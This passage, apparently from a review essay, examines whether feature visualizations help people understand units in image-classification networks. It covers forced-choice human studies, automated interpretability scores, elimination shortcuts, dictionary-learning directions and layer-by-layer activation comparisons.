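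The blurred condition raises a more serious doubt. Its references mark the decisive part of each photograph, which nearly gives people the information the task asks for, yet they helped no more than the others. People may already notice the decisive part without the marking. Or the task may be so hard, for reasons unrelated to the references, that even a much better explanation would barely raise the score. If so, the four kinds of reference tied partly because scores on this task can't separate good explanations from mediocre ones.

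The results also allow a reading more favourable to feature visualizations. In the earlier online task, where people chose between two different photographs, they scored 84 per cent when shown example photographs and 65 per cent when shown feature visualizations. That gap disappeared in this task, perhaps because photographs convey a theme well but are worse at showing which part of a picture matters. The task could also have been harder, pushing all the scores towards chance, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

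The group's *Mechanistic Interpretability* page at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems currently summarizes the two studies more bluntly, as finding that feature visualization conveys no more information to people than "simple baselines". This is right if the baselines are other images, such as photographs, but both studies found that feature visualizations help more than no images at all.

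### What a square patch cannot test

Zimmermann and colleagues pointed out that a square of fixed size and shape limits how precisely a test can cover the part of the image that drives the unit. In the dog example that motivated the experiment, a 90-pixel square might cover the eyes in a close-up and leave most of the face visible, but the same square hides the whole head when the dog is photographed across a lawn. In that second photograph, a person who believes the unit responds to eyes and a person who believes it responds to faces will give the same correct answer. So participants can often succeed without knowing the exact cause, though less easily than in the earlier task.

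Covering part of an image with a square also works poorly for features that are spread out. If a unit responds to fur, and fur fills the picture, the square hides about the same amount of fur wherever it is placed. And because the square hides colour, texture and shape together, the test cannot show whether a participant knows which of these the unit responds to.

Optimized images also provide different information from what the task requires. *What is Missing?* (2026) treats feature visualization as an intervention that replaces the entire input with the image that activates the unit most. Such an image shows that certain content is enough to produce a high activation, whereas the task is to find the part of an existing photograph that the unit's activation depends on most. These are often the same, but they needn't be. If a unit responds to either eyes or snouts, its synthetic image would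 contain plenty of both, but covering the eyes in a photograph might lower its activation very little. Neurons that respond to the absence of something, the main subject of *What is Missing?*, are even harder to study with this kind of test, because neither a set of strongly activating images nor a covered square shows directly what has to be absent.

The team was right to find the important region by measuring what happens when it is removed. It would be simpler to look for the place where the unit's activation is highest, but that can give the wrong region. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives an example from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to split a layer's activations into many directions that each stand for one concept. One direction, labelled "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor in the background. Tracing the activation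 back through the network showed that it came from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

Later researchers have tried more precise interventions than a blank square. In *LINE* (2026), an image generator removes only the object that a unit supposedly responds to, such as a barometer, and redraws the rest of the scene as it was. The drop in activation shows whether the proposed label was right. One setup in *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) changes the feature instead of the photograph. It shows two reconstructions of an image, one with the feature turned down and one with it turned up, and the task is to name the property that changes.

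These methods could separate eyes from faces where a square can't, but they introduce a new source of error. A blank square always hides exactly what it covers, while the generator used in *LINE* sometimes fails to remove the object or adds artifacts. When the activation then doesn't change as predicted, it is unclear whether the label or the edit was wrong.

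## Does the finding hold for other networks and for less extreme images?

Both earlier studies used Inception V1, the network on which researchers had developed and tuned feature visualization. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the forced-choice test on nine networks. Photographs led to higher accuracy than feature visualizations in every network where the study compared the two. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme query photographs, accuracy dropped sharply with both kinds of reference.

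### Nine networks, 84 units each

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether networks had become easier to understand as they grew, and they had two reasons to hope so. Networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people would recognize. Larger networks also have more units, so they may be less likely to pack several unrelated features into one unit. The nine networks differed in size, design, training data and resistance to adversarial examples.

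| Network | Purpose in the comparison | Synthetic images tested |
|---|---|---|
| Inception V1 | Oldest and smallest (6.8 million adjustable weights) | Yes |
| ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 | Greater depth or width | Yes |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Training against adversarial examples | Yes |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 400 million training images instead of about 1 million | Yes |
| ViT-B/32 | A transformer, which processes the image as a sequence of patches | No |
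| CLIP ViT-B/32 | A transformer with the larger training set | No |
| ConvNeXt-B | Recent convolutional design (89 million weights) | Yes |

For each network, the team picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, 84 times. Drawing from all units at once would have favoured late layers, which usually have more units. In a pilot with lab members, two networks differed by 10 percentage points. The team considered a gap of that size relevant in practice and chose a sample large enough to detect it, so the study could have missed smaller differences between networks.

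More than 1,900 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each did at least five practice trials, 40 real trials and five obvious catch trials, with feedback throughout. The team recruited until 63 people had passed the quality checks for each combination of network and reference image type, which gave 30 answers per unit.

Only people with at least 2,000 approved tasks on the site and an approval rate of 99 per cent could join. The team then excluded anyone who needed more than three attempts at the practice trials, missed more than one catch trial, chose the same side more than 90 per cent of the time, or worked implausibly fast or slowly. Of 133,310 responses, 76,000 passed. The team rejected 10,570 of the rest only because a technical fault had let some people take part more than once. Excluding 43 per cent of the data is a lot, but none of these rules depends on accuracy in the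 real trials, so they could not have favoured photographs directly.

### Making the visualizations comparable

The 2017 recipe depends heavily on two settings, the number of optimization steps and the weight of the diversity term. The team found that the values chosen for Inception V1 did not work well for other networks, and that sometimes even two units in the same layer needed different values. Any fixed choice would have put some networks at a disadvantage, so the team wrote a procedure that sets both values separately for each unit.

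The optimizer runs for at least 2,500 steps and stops once the gradient, averaged over a long window of recent steps, is no longer shrinking. To set the diversity weight, the procedure first finds the highest activation that any photograph in the dataset produces and checks that synthetic images made without the diversity term exceed it. It then multiplies the weight by ten repeatedly until the synthetic images no longer reach that activation, and narrows down the largest acceptable weight in six more steps. The resulting images are as varied as possible while still activating the unit at least as strongly as every photograph does. One round of optimization took between two and 90 minutes on a graphics card.

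This rules out optimizer failure as the reason for poor scores on the newer networks. Inception V1 still has some advantage, because the team kept the rest of the method, which earlier researchers had refined mostly on that network.

The researchers made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers, so the comparison between synthetic images and photographs covers seven networks. The standard method gave incoherent pictures. A published adaptation by Ghiasi and colleagues seemed to work only because one of its steps adds large-scale noise, which the researchers regarded as little more than a random search for images that activate the unit.

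### Photographs ahead in all seven

Participants did better with photographs than with synthetic images for every network. With photographs as references, they chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time, whichever network the units came from. With synthetic images, their averages ranged from roughly 55 to 75 per cent.

Participants were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images for every network. With photographs, answers they were very sure of were right more often than answers they were unsure of for almost all networks. With synthetic images, this held for two networks at most. A researcher who feels certain about what a unit does after seeing its feature visualization therefore has little reason to trust that feeling.

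Units that were easy with one kind of image were not reliably easy with the other. The team found a moderate correlation for a few networks but no general trend. This fits the earlier lab result that synthetic images helped more for some individual units.

Scale did not improve people's accuracy. They did slightly worse with the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than with Inception V1, although most differences between networks were not significant. With synthetic images, accuracy seemed to fall as the networks became better classifiers, but there was no such trend with photographs. These rankings of networks are less certain than the comparison between synthetic images and photographs, because *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found that the score people can reach by elimination differs between networks.

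### The network that should have suited feature visualization

Feature visualization was most likely to help with the robust ResNet-50. To make a network adversarially robust, researchers train it on images altered to fool it, so that tiny changes to the pixels no longer produce large changes in its output. Sensitivity to such changes is part of why optimization produces static, so in a robust network the optimizer should have to produce a recognizable image to raise a unit's activation. Earlier studies had reported that visualizations of robust networks look better.

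Accuracy with synthetic images was also substantially and significantly higher for the robust ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one, and significantly higher than for every other network except Inception V1. So part of the shortfall in ordinary networks comes from how they respond to small pixel changes, but photographs were still far more helpful for the robust network, which has much less of that weakness.

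### Less extreme query images

Like the earlier experiments, the nine-network study at first took its query images from the very ends of the ranking. For each unit, the team ranked the roughly 1.3 million ImageNet training images by activation, set aside the top 180 as candidate references and took the strongly activating query images from the next 20. Participants therefore had to recognize an image from the top 0.02 per cent.

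They then repeated the test on ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 with the same reference images, but took the query images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations and from the matching percentiles at the low end. A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99 per cent of the images do, although about 13,000 others activate it more strongly.

With photographs as references, accuracy fell sharply at the first of these steps and kept falling as the query images became less extreme. With synthetic references, it fell close to chance. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested synthetic references at only one harder level, and only on ResNet-50, because the scores had been low to begin with. They describe this level in the text as the small step to the 99th percentile, but in the plot they label it "hard", the name they otherwise use for the 95th.

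Almost every unit became harder to predict. Among the units that people had understood almost perfectly on the easy version, some remained fairly predictable and others became much harder to predict. Because of an oversight, only 63 of the 80 units in this test were the same at all difficulty levels, but the pattern was no different when the team analyzed only those 63.

The harder task could be unfair if one kind of image caused a small cluster of very high activations in a unit and another kind caused a separate, lower cluster. References from the first cluster would not help anyone recognize images from the second. The team looked at the distribution of activations for 15 random units and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. They concluded that the query images at all levels probably reflect the same behaviour.

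This check has two weaknesses. The 15 units came from Inception V1, which was not in the difficulty test. More importantly, a unit's activations can taper off smoothly even if the images that produce them look different. For example, it could respond most strongly to dogs, somewhat less to fur coats and less still to brown carpets.

### The peak and the rest of the range

Other evidence suggests that units often behave like this. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the images causing a neuron's lower activations are often very different from the top images and can't be reliably predicted from them. They also found that the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of the neuron's effect on the network. They propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts.

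Written explanations have the same problem. In a crowdsourced test of automatically written descriptions of neurons, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that methods built only on highly activating inputs produced descriptions too specific to fit the lower activations.

Both kinds of reference image in these experiments thus show the peak of a unit's response and reveal little about its ordinary behaviour. Feature visualization is designed to show only the peak, but a researcher could also show photographs from the middle of the range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel always took the references from the extreme end, so we can't tell from their data whether a wider selection would have kept accuracy up.

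### Replacing the participant

The nine-network study cost about $12,000 and covered 767 units. Testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in Inception V1 would have cost about $25,000 more. The team therefore released its data, hoping that someone would build an automatic measure that matches people's judgments. The final version of the dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), has more than 130,000 responses, with the choice, confidence rating and time taken for each, along with the images shown to participants.

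The team expected units that respond in one clear spot of the image to be easier for people than units whose response is spread out, and units that rarely respond to be easier than units that often do. Neither property predicted which units people found easy.

Comparing the images themselves worked much better. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues reran the nine-network experiment with simulated participants that judge how similar a query image is to the references. They used photographs as references because people had done consistently worse with feature visualizations.

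Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, turned this idea into the Machine Interpretability Score. It uses the same task that people were given, with nine strongly activating photographs $E^+$, nine weakly activating ones $E^-$ and two query images. DreamSim, a program trained on human judgments of how similar two pictures look, replaces the participant. The calculation has three steps.

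1. For a query image $q$, average its DreamSim similarity to the nine images in each set, which gives $s(q, E^+)$ and $s(q, E^-)$.
2. Subtract one from the other to see which set the query resembles more: $\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$.
3. Compare the two queries. If $q^+$ is the correct answer and $q^-$ the wrong one, the probability of choosing correctly is

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big),$$

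where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly a difference in similarity becomes near-certainty.

Suppose the correct query has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating photographs and 0.3 to the others, while the wrong query has 0.35 and 0.45. Then $\Delta$ is 0.3 for the correct query and −0.1 for the wrong one, so the program favours the right answer. If the two queries were equally close to both sets, $p$ would be 0.5, or chance. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks with different images. The researchers fitted only $\alpha$ to human data, using 5 per cent of the units in the dataset.

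### How well the measure matches people

Across individual units, the score correlated with human accuracy at 0.80. The researchers estimated that the correlation could reach only about 0.82, because human accuracy was measured from about 30 answers per unit and is therefore noisy. When the score and human accuracy were averaged over each network, the correlation was 0.98. Two older similarity programs, LPIPS and DISTS, ranked the networks just as well but reached only 0.50 and 0.70 for individual units, so the match for individual units depends on how closely the program's measure of similarity follows people's judgments.

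Correlating with existing data is easier than predicting new results, so the researchers also tested the measure on new units. For Inception V1 and ResNet-50, they chose the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then recruited 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on random units. The correlation on the new data was 0.85.

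The researchers used the measure to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. Inception V1 scored highest, and better classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Most of the difference between networks came from their worst units, some of which scored barely above chance. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders on one layer of Inception V1 and saw no strong benefit over its original channels, which already averaged 0.91.

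All of these large-scale results use photographs as references, so they don't extend the comparison with feature visualizations beyond the seven networks. In a smaller check, the researchers gave the program the synthetic references from the human study without adjusting anything. The program's averages for each network were low, roughly 0.55 to 0.70, and again closely matched the pattern of the human averages, with a correlation of 0.95.

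The Machine Interpretability Score agrees with people better than some other automatic measures agree with one another. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures that researchers use for sparse autoencoders in vision networks. These did not correlate with one another, or with a score based on a language model that the paper had checked in a user study. The comparison did not include the Machine Interpretability Score. Its designers warned that people might build networks that score well on it but remain hard to understand.

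DreamSim compares how images look and has no information about the unit beyond the pictures in the task. Yet it reproduces most of the human results, including the low scores with synthetic images. This strengthens the objection that photographs may help people more than synthetic images partly because they look more like the query photographs.

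## Do these tests measure understanding?

The forced-choice test counts people as understanding a unit if they can pick the photograph that activates it more. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues defend measuring how people judge a unit instead of defining what makes it interpretable, because nobody has managed to state necessary and sufficient conditions for many everyday categories. But if a program that only compares pictures can come close to the human scores, people may also be choosing correctly without knowing what the unit does.

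### Photographs as both hints and questions

People who saw photographs as references had an advantage because the query images were photographs too. Photographs of trams tend to share streets, rails and lighting, so a participant can match a new one to nine others without knowing what in them activates the unit. Optimized images contain far fewer of these cues.

Borowski and colleagues replied that feature visualizations are meant to explain responses to real images. They also pointed out that advocates of the method had considered it a strength that the images need not look like photographs, because this was supposed to show more precisely what a unit responds to. If it does, someone who has learned from an optimized image that a unit responds to stripes should be able to find the striped photograph, however odd the optimized image looked.

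I find the case for real query images convincing, but it doesn't show whether the people who did better with photographs understood more. In the task with covered squares, Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to choose between two copies of the same photograph, so overall resemblance to the references could not favour either copy. The advantage of using photographs as references disappeared. We would expect this if much of the advantage came from resemblance, although the two tasks differ in other ways too. Photographs are still the better references for guessing which other photographs will activate a unit, whatever the reason.

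### Ruling out the wrong answer

The main layout also shows weakly activating references, which some participants in the first lab experiment used to rule out one of the query images.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues measured how well people can score this way. They used trials from the nine-network study for two networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000. These middle images carry little or no information about what the unit responds to, so anyone relying on them should score 50 per cent.

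On ResNet-50, 62 people completed 2,480 trials and were right 60.0 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0). On ViT-B/32, 46 people completed 1,840 trials and were right 53.6 per cent of the time (51.3 to 55.9). Both scores are significantly above chance.

In the nine-network study, ResNet-50 had scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 80 per cent, with photographs as references. Colin and colleagues subtracted the new baselines, which reversed the ranking, with ViT-B/32 at about 26 points and ResNet-50 at about 23. They concluded that raw scores from this test can't be compared across networks.

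The reversal depends on the subtraction, though. A network with a higher baseline also has less room above it. If people solve some trials by elimination or luck and must recognize the unit's pattern in the rest, the share of the rest that they solve is

$$s = \frac{p - b}{1 - b},$$

where $p$ is the score and $b$ the baseline. With $b = 0.5$ this is the familiar correction for guessing. With the measured baselines it gives 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 0.569 for ViT-B/32, which is practically a tie. So the control undermines the original ranking without establishing the opposite one.

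### Could elimination explain the advantage of photographs?

Answering by elimination could have widened the gap between photographs and synthetic images. In each condition, the weakly activating references were the same kind of image as the strongly activating ones. People who saw photographs could compare the wrong query photograph with nine similar photographs, while people who saw synthetic images had to compare it with nine optimized images, which is probably harder.

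But elimination can't be the whole explanation. Borowski and colleagues' second experiment included two layouts with no weakly activating images, and photographs helped more in both. The photographs' lead was 8 points with a single strongly activating image and 19 points in the full layout. Elimination and the larger number of strongly activating images may each account for some of that increase.

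Elimination is also probably too weak to explain the 19-point gap on Inception V1, even if it worked only with photographs and never with synthetic images. On ResNet-50, it raised scores by 10 points for people who had nothing else to go on, and it should help less when the strongly activating images already give the answer. The baseline for Inception V1 could be higher than for ResNet-50, though.

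Elimination is a bigger problem for the lowest scores. For some of the networks in the nine-network study, people scored only about 55 to 60 per cent with synthetic references, no better than people did on ResNet-50 when the images on one side were uninformative. For those networks, people may have learned almost nothing from the synthetic images of strong activation.

Another way to study the shortcut is to block it, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) did in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They noticed that a unit's most and least activating images often show different kinds of thing. If all the weakly activating images show monkeys, it is easier to notice that the unit is not about monkeys than to work out what it is about. They therefore searched each unit's 400 least activating images for nine whose ImageNet labels matched those of its strongly activating references.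 When they found too few, they matched on broader categories, going up to four steps up the WordNet hierarchy. This worked for all but one of 80 units, which they dropped.

With matched categories, accuracy on single channels of ResNet-50 was 76.2 per cent, compared with 78.8 per cent in the ordinary version of the task. On the recognize-or-guess assumption, the 60 per cent score in the other control means that participants can settle about a fifth of the trials by elimination. If they could do so equally often no matter how clear the strongly activating images were, blocking elimination should have lowered accuracy by about 5 points. The actual drop was about half that.

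People may fall back on elimination mainly when the strongly activating images don't help them. Or the control may have blocked only part of the shortcut, which is what Colin and colleagues thought after looking through the trials. A unit that responds to fish scales will activate most on fish and least on other animals, so there may be no good set of weakly activating fish to show.

### Are single channels the right thing to explain?

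A low score might also come mostly from the unit rather than from the images meant to explain it. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks encode more patterns than they have channels by spreading each pattern over several channels, and each channel takes part in several patterns. Such a channel is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things, so no set of reference images could give people a single correct idea of it.

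Some older evidence suggests that channels are a sensible choice. *Network Dissection* (2017) started from the 256 channels in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, in a version trained on photographs of places. The researchers applied a random rotation, which turns every unit into a mixture of the original channels. The larger the rotation, the fewer interpretable units they found. So the channels are easier to interpret than random directions, but some other set of directions could still be better. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) argued that, in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the principal components of the activations (the directions along which they vary most) gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than individual neurons did.

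The 2024 study by Colin and colleagues put the question to people. They recruited 481 participants, of whom 392 passed the quality checks, and compared single channels with directions that they found by dictionary learning, a family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Their version starts from a table $A$ with one row per image and one column per channel. None of its entries is negative, because the network has already set the negative values to zero. The method looks for two smaller tables, also without negative entries, whose product is as close as possible to $A$:

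$$\min_{Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0} \big\lVert A - Z D^{\top} \big\rVert_F .$$

Each column of $D$ is a direction that combines channels in fixed proportions. Each row of $Z$ lists how much of each direction an image contains. The team preferred this method to sparse autoencoders because it is more stable, and because sparse autoencoders can learn directions with negative entries even though the layer's activations are never negative.

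The comparison is fair only if each direction has a comparable channel, so they built matched pairs:

1. Take a channel and find the 300 images that activate it most.
2. Learn ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images.
3. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest of the ten across the 300 images.
4. Rank a set of 2,900 images by that direction and draw references and queries from the two ends, as for a channel.

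Half of the participants saw channels and half saw directions. All the reference images were photographs.

| Version of the task | Network | Channels | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ResNet-50 | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 83.5 ± 1.4% |
| Matched categories | ResNet-50 | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 85.1 ± 1.4% |
| Matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1 ± 1.6% | 81.5 ± 1.5% |

The ± figures are 95 per cent confidence intervals. People did significantly better with directions in all three experiments. Blocking the category shortcut widened the difference on ResNet-50 from about 5 points to 9, so the advantage of directions did not come from easier elimination. The advantage also grew in deeper layers. Accuracy with directions rose with depth (correlations of 0.35 and 0.38 in the two networks), while accuracy with channels showed no reliable trend.

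A direction could be easy to recognize without affecting what the network does. The team therefore measured how sensitive the network's output was to each unit. The output was as sensitive to the directions as to their matched channels in ResNet-50, and slightly more sensitive to the directions in VGG16.

The choice of unit also changed the comparison between networks. ResNet-50 and VGG16 did not differ significantly when the test used channels, but ResNet-50 was ahead by about 4 points when it used directions. The proposed reason is that ResNet-50 spreads its patterns over more channels. On a scale from 0 (an even spread over all channels) to 1 (a single channel), its directions averaged 0.40 and VGG16's averaged 0.45. The difference is small but fits the idea that a test of single channels penalizes networks with more superposition. The advantage of directions may not hold everywhere, since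 Zimmermann and colleagues saw no strong benefit from sparse autoencoders on a layer of Inception V1.

A poor choice of unit should lower scores with both synthetic images and photographs. It would explain part of the gap between them only if it lowered scores with synthetic images more, and an experiment that used only photographs can't show that.

These tests also measure something narrower than understanding. Colin and colleagues call a unit interpretable if the images that activate it most strongly share a pattern that people can recognize in a new image. People can recognize that pattern and still be wrong about what causes the unit to activate, as with the dog-eye unit.

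### Pointing to a feature and describing it

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. In the first, called localizability, people click where they think the feature appears in a new photograph. In the second, called semanticity, they describe the feature in one sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

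The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the last layer of six vision transformers. Two were classifiers trained on labelled images, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B. The other four were foundation models, which are general-purpose networks that other systems build on. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images paired with text.

To test comparable features in every model, the researchers picked one image from each of 559 broad categories and took the three features that mattered most to each model's classification of it. This gave about 500 to 1,300 different features per model. Earlier studies had tested about 80 units per network, many times each. In a pilot, testing more features gave a more stable estimate of a whole model than testing each feature more often.

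#### How the team scored the answers

For the clicks, the team needed to know where a feature really was active in the new photograph. They used RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes, to produce a heatmap. Let $p$ be the share of the heatmap's pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with a value below the map's average. The score is

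$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\, \dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\, \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For example, if 70 per cent of the pixels are below average heat and someone clicks on a pixel hotter than 85 per cent of all pixels, the score is 0.75. A click on a pixel of average heat always scores 0.5, which the team treats as chance. But random clicks would average 0.4 in this example, because most of them would land on below-average pixels. The score is therefore less neutral between concentrated and spread-out features than its name, "chance-anchored", implies.

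The team scored descriptions for plausibility and agreement. For plausibility, they took the nine photographs that activate the feature most, cropped each to the region around its strongest activation, and used CLIP to measure how well the description fits the crops. Descriptions paired with images from a different feature score 0.19 on average. Because the images are cropped, a precise description such as "stingray's bulging eyes" can score higher than "stingray". For agreement, they used a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

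#### What they found

| Measure (median per model, except confidence) | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability (0–100) | 80.3 | 86 | 71 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

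The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people. All four foundation models were less interpretable than ViT-B, the ordinary classifier of the same size, on the three measures other than confidence. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), a companion study, found the same with the pointing task.

Interpretability did not correlate significantly with performance at classifying images or outlining the objects in them. Features active in a small, well-defined region were easier to locate and describe (rank correlations of 0.91 with localizability and 0.99 with plausibility). With only six models, such correlations can easily reflect some other difference between the models.

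DINOv2 got the highest confidence ratings but came last on localizability and agreement, so confidence was unreliable here, as it was with synthetic images in the nine-network study.

#### Do the new tasks come closer to understanding?

People can't point to the right place by elimination, but common sense can still help them. In the task with covered squares, they could do fairly well by assuming that the main object mattered, and the same assumption would often lead them to click in the right place here. The instructions warned participants that the feature was not necessarily about the main object, but everyone saw the explanation before clicking, so we don't know how well people would have done without the explanation.

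The heatmaps only estimate where a feature is active. When the team rescored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, every score fell by 6 to 14 points. ViT-B stayed first, but the order of some other models changed.

Writing a description is closer to what most people mean by understanding, and it doesn't favour photographs just because the question is about photographs. But plausibility scores measure whether the words fit the photographs that activate the feature most, and a wrong description can fit them well. If a feature responds to dog eyes, "a dog's face" would probably score well above chance. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they had no reliable way to check a free description against the model. One possible check is to edit the described thing out of a photograph and see whether the activation falls, as *LINE* does to test proposed labels.

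Neither task compares feature visualizations with dataset examples. Every participant saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and nine heatmaps together, so we can't tell from ViT-B's score of 86 which of them people used. Researchers could give the synthetic image to one group and the photographs to another, and ask both groups to point and describe. That would repeat the original comparison without letting participants answer by elimination, and the written descriptions would also remove much of the advantage that photographs had.

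## Why might feature visualizations help less?

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, wrote that dataset examples help people more because feature visualizations lack realism and because researchers use them in isolation from other kinds of explanation. They gave both reasons in one sentence of the paper's limitations discussion and tested neither. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), repeats the sentence, while *Feature Accentuation* (2024) mentions both reasons only as a possibility.

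Showing feature visualizations on their own can't fully explain why they help less, because in the task with covered squares, people who saw both kinds of image did no better than people who saw only one. Lack of realism is harder to assess because it could do harm in different ways. Unrealistic images may be hard for people to read. They may also activate the network differently from photographs, in which case even a perfect reader would learn something that doesn't apply to photographs. Practice or clearer pictures could solve the first problem but not the second.

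### How far the images are from photographs

A network can easily tell feature visualizations from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, trained a small network with six convolutional layers to separate ImageNet photographs from feature visualizations of Inception V1, including unfinished ones from all stages of the optimization. It classified 99.5 per cent of new images correctly, and 99.2 per cent when the visualizations came from a robust ResNet-50, without further training. This doesn't show that people can't understand feature visualizations, since a network could probably also learn to tell line drawings from photographs, and people understand line drawings well.

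A more worrying problem is that networks often misclassify feature visualizations. Görgün and colleagues used the 2017 method to make images for output units, each of which stands for one ImageNet class, and then passed each image back through the same network. ResNet-50 assigned only 21 per cent of its images to the intended class, compared with 60 per cent for ConvNeXt and between 16 and 25 per cent for a DenseNet and two vision transformers. The optimizer raises the chosen output, but nothing stops it from raising another output even more. The paper proposes a rival method, so a team that tuned the 2017 method more carefully might have got better results.

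Görgün and colleagues also plotted how a network's second-to-last layer represents five dog breeds. Photographs formed five separate clusters, one for each breed. The standard feature visualizations for all five breeds fell at a single point, away from any photograph. The plot reduces many dimensions to two, so its distances are unreliable, but it suggests that the visualizations had lost what distinguishes the breeds.

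### Does the network process them like photographs?

Geirhos and colleagues designed a check that compares the network's activations layer by layer. Cats have paws and pointed ears, so two photographs of cats should activate some of the same units in the layers before the "cat" output. A good feature visualization for "cat" should activate those units too.

They applied the check to output units of Inception V1, because everyone knows which class each of these units stands for. In each layer, they measured how similar the activations were for three kinds of pair:

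- two photographs of the same class, such as two cats, which gives the highest similarity one could hope for;
- two photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane, which gives the similarity of unrelated images;
- a photograph of a class and a feature visualization for that class.

They used Spearman's rank correlation. For each image, they ranked all the activations in a layer from strongest to weakest, then calculated the correlation between the two images' ranks. The correlation is 1 if the activations have the same order for both images and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

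To make layers comparable, they rescaled the result. If $r_{\text{same}}$, $r_{\text{diff}}$ and $r_{\text{vis}}$ are the average correlations for the three kinds of pair in the order listed, the score of the feature visualizations in that layer is

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

Suppose the average correlation is 0.3 for two photographs of cats, 0.1 for photographs of a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.15 for a photograph of a cat and a feature visualization of "cat". The score is then 0.25, so the visualization is a quarter of the way from an unrelated photograph to another photograph of a cat.

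The team estimated that comparing all the photographs in ImageNet's validation set would take about 1,800 years, because the network has 138 layers and sublayers and its largest layer has 802,816 activations. They therefore drew ten classes at random, made ten feature visualizations for each, excluded photographs that the network misclassified, and compared a sample of the pairs.

Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the feature visualizations scored close to 0, meaning that a photograph of a cat was about as similar to a feature visualization of "cat" as to a photograph of a pizza. The score rose only in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same pattern.

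Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. They accepted that a visualization's colours and edges may differ from those of photographs, but argued that it should produce similar activations to photographs in the middle and late layers, which the 2017 article had described as responding to parts of objects and to complex concepts. In many of the middle layers, it did not. They also warned against reading too much into the rise in similarity at the end, because similar activations in a late layer can arise in different ways. Some rise is expected, since the visualizations were optimized to activate the same output.

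A reviewer wondered whether feature visualizations scored badly only because they differ from the photographs the network was trained on. The team recalculated the two benchmarks with photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has new photographs of the same classes, and NINCO, which contains only things that are not ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same class still produced much more similar activations than a feature visualization and an ImageNet photograph did. So an ordinary change of subject can't explain the result. The team acknowledged that feature visualizations may differ from ImageNet photographs far more than NINCO photographs do, which would fit the idea that feature visualizations fail because they are unrealistic.

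### What the check can and can't detect

Feature visualizations score higher on the check when they resemble whole photographs, which isn't quite what a good explanation needs. Suppose a feature visualization for "aeroplane" leaves out the sky because sky doesn't cause the response. Advocates of the method hoped for this, but it lowers the score because sky is common in photographs of aeroplanes.

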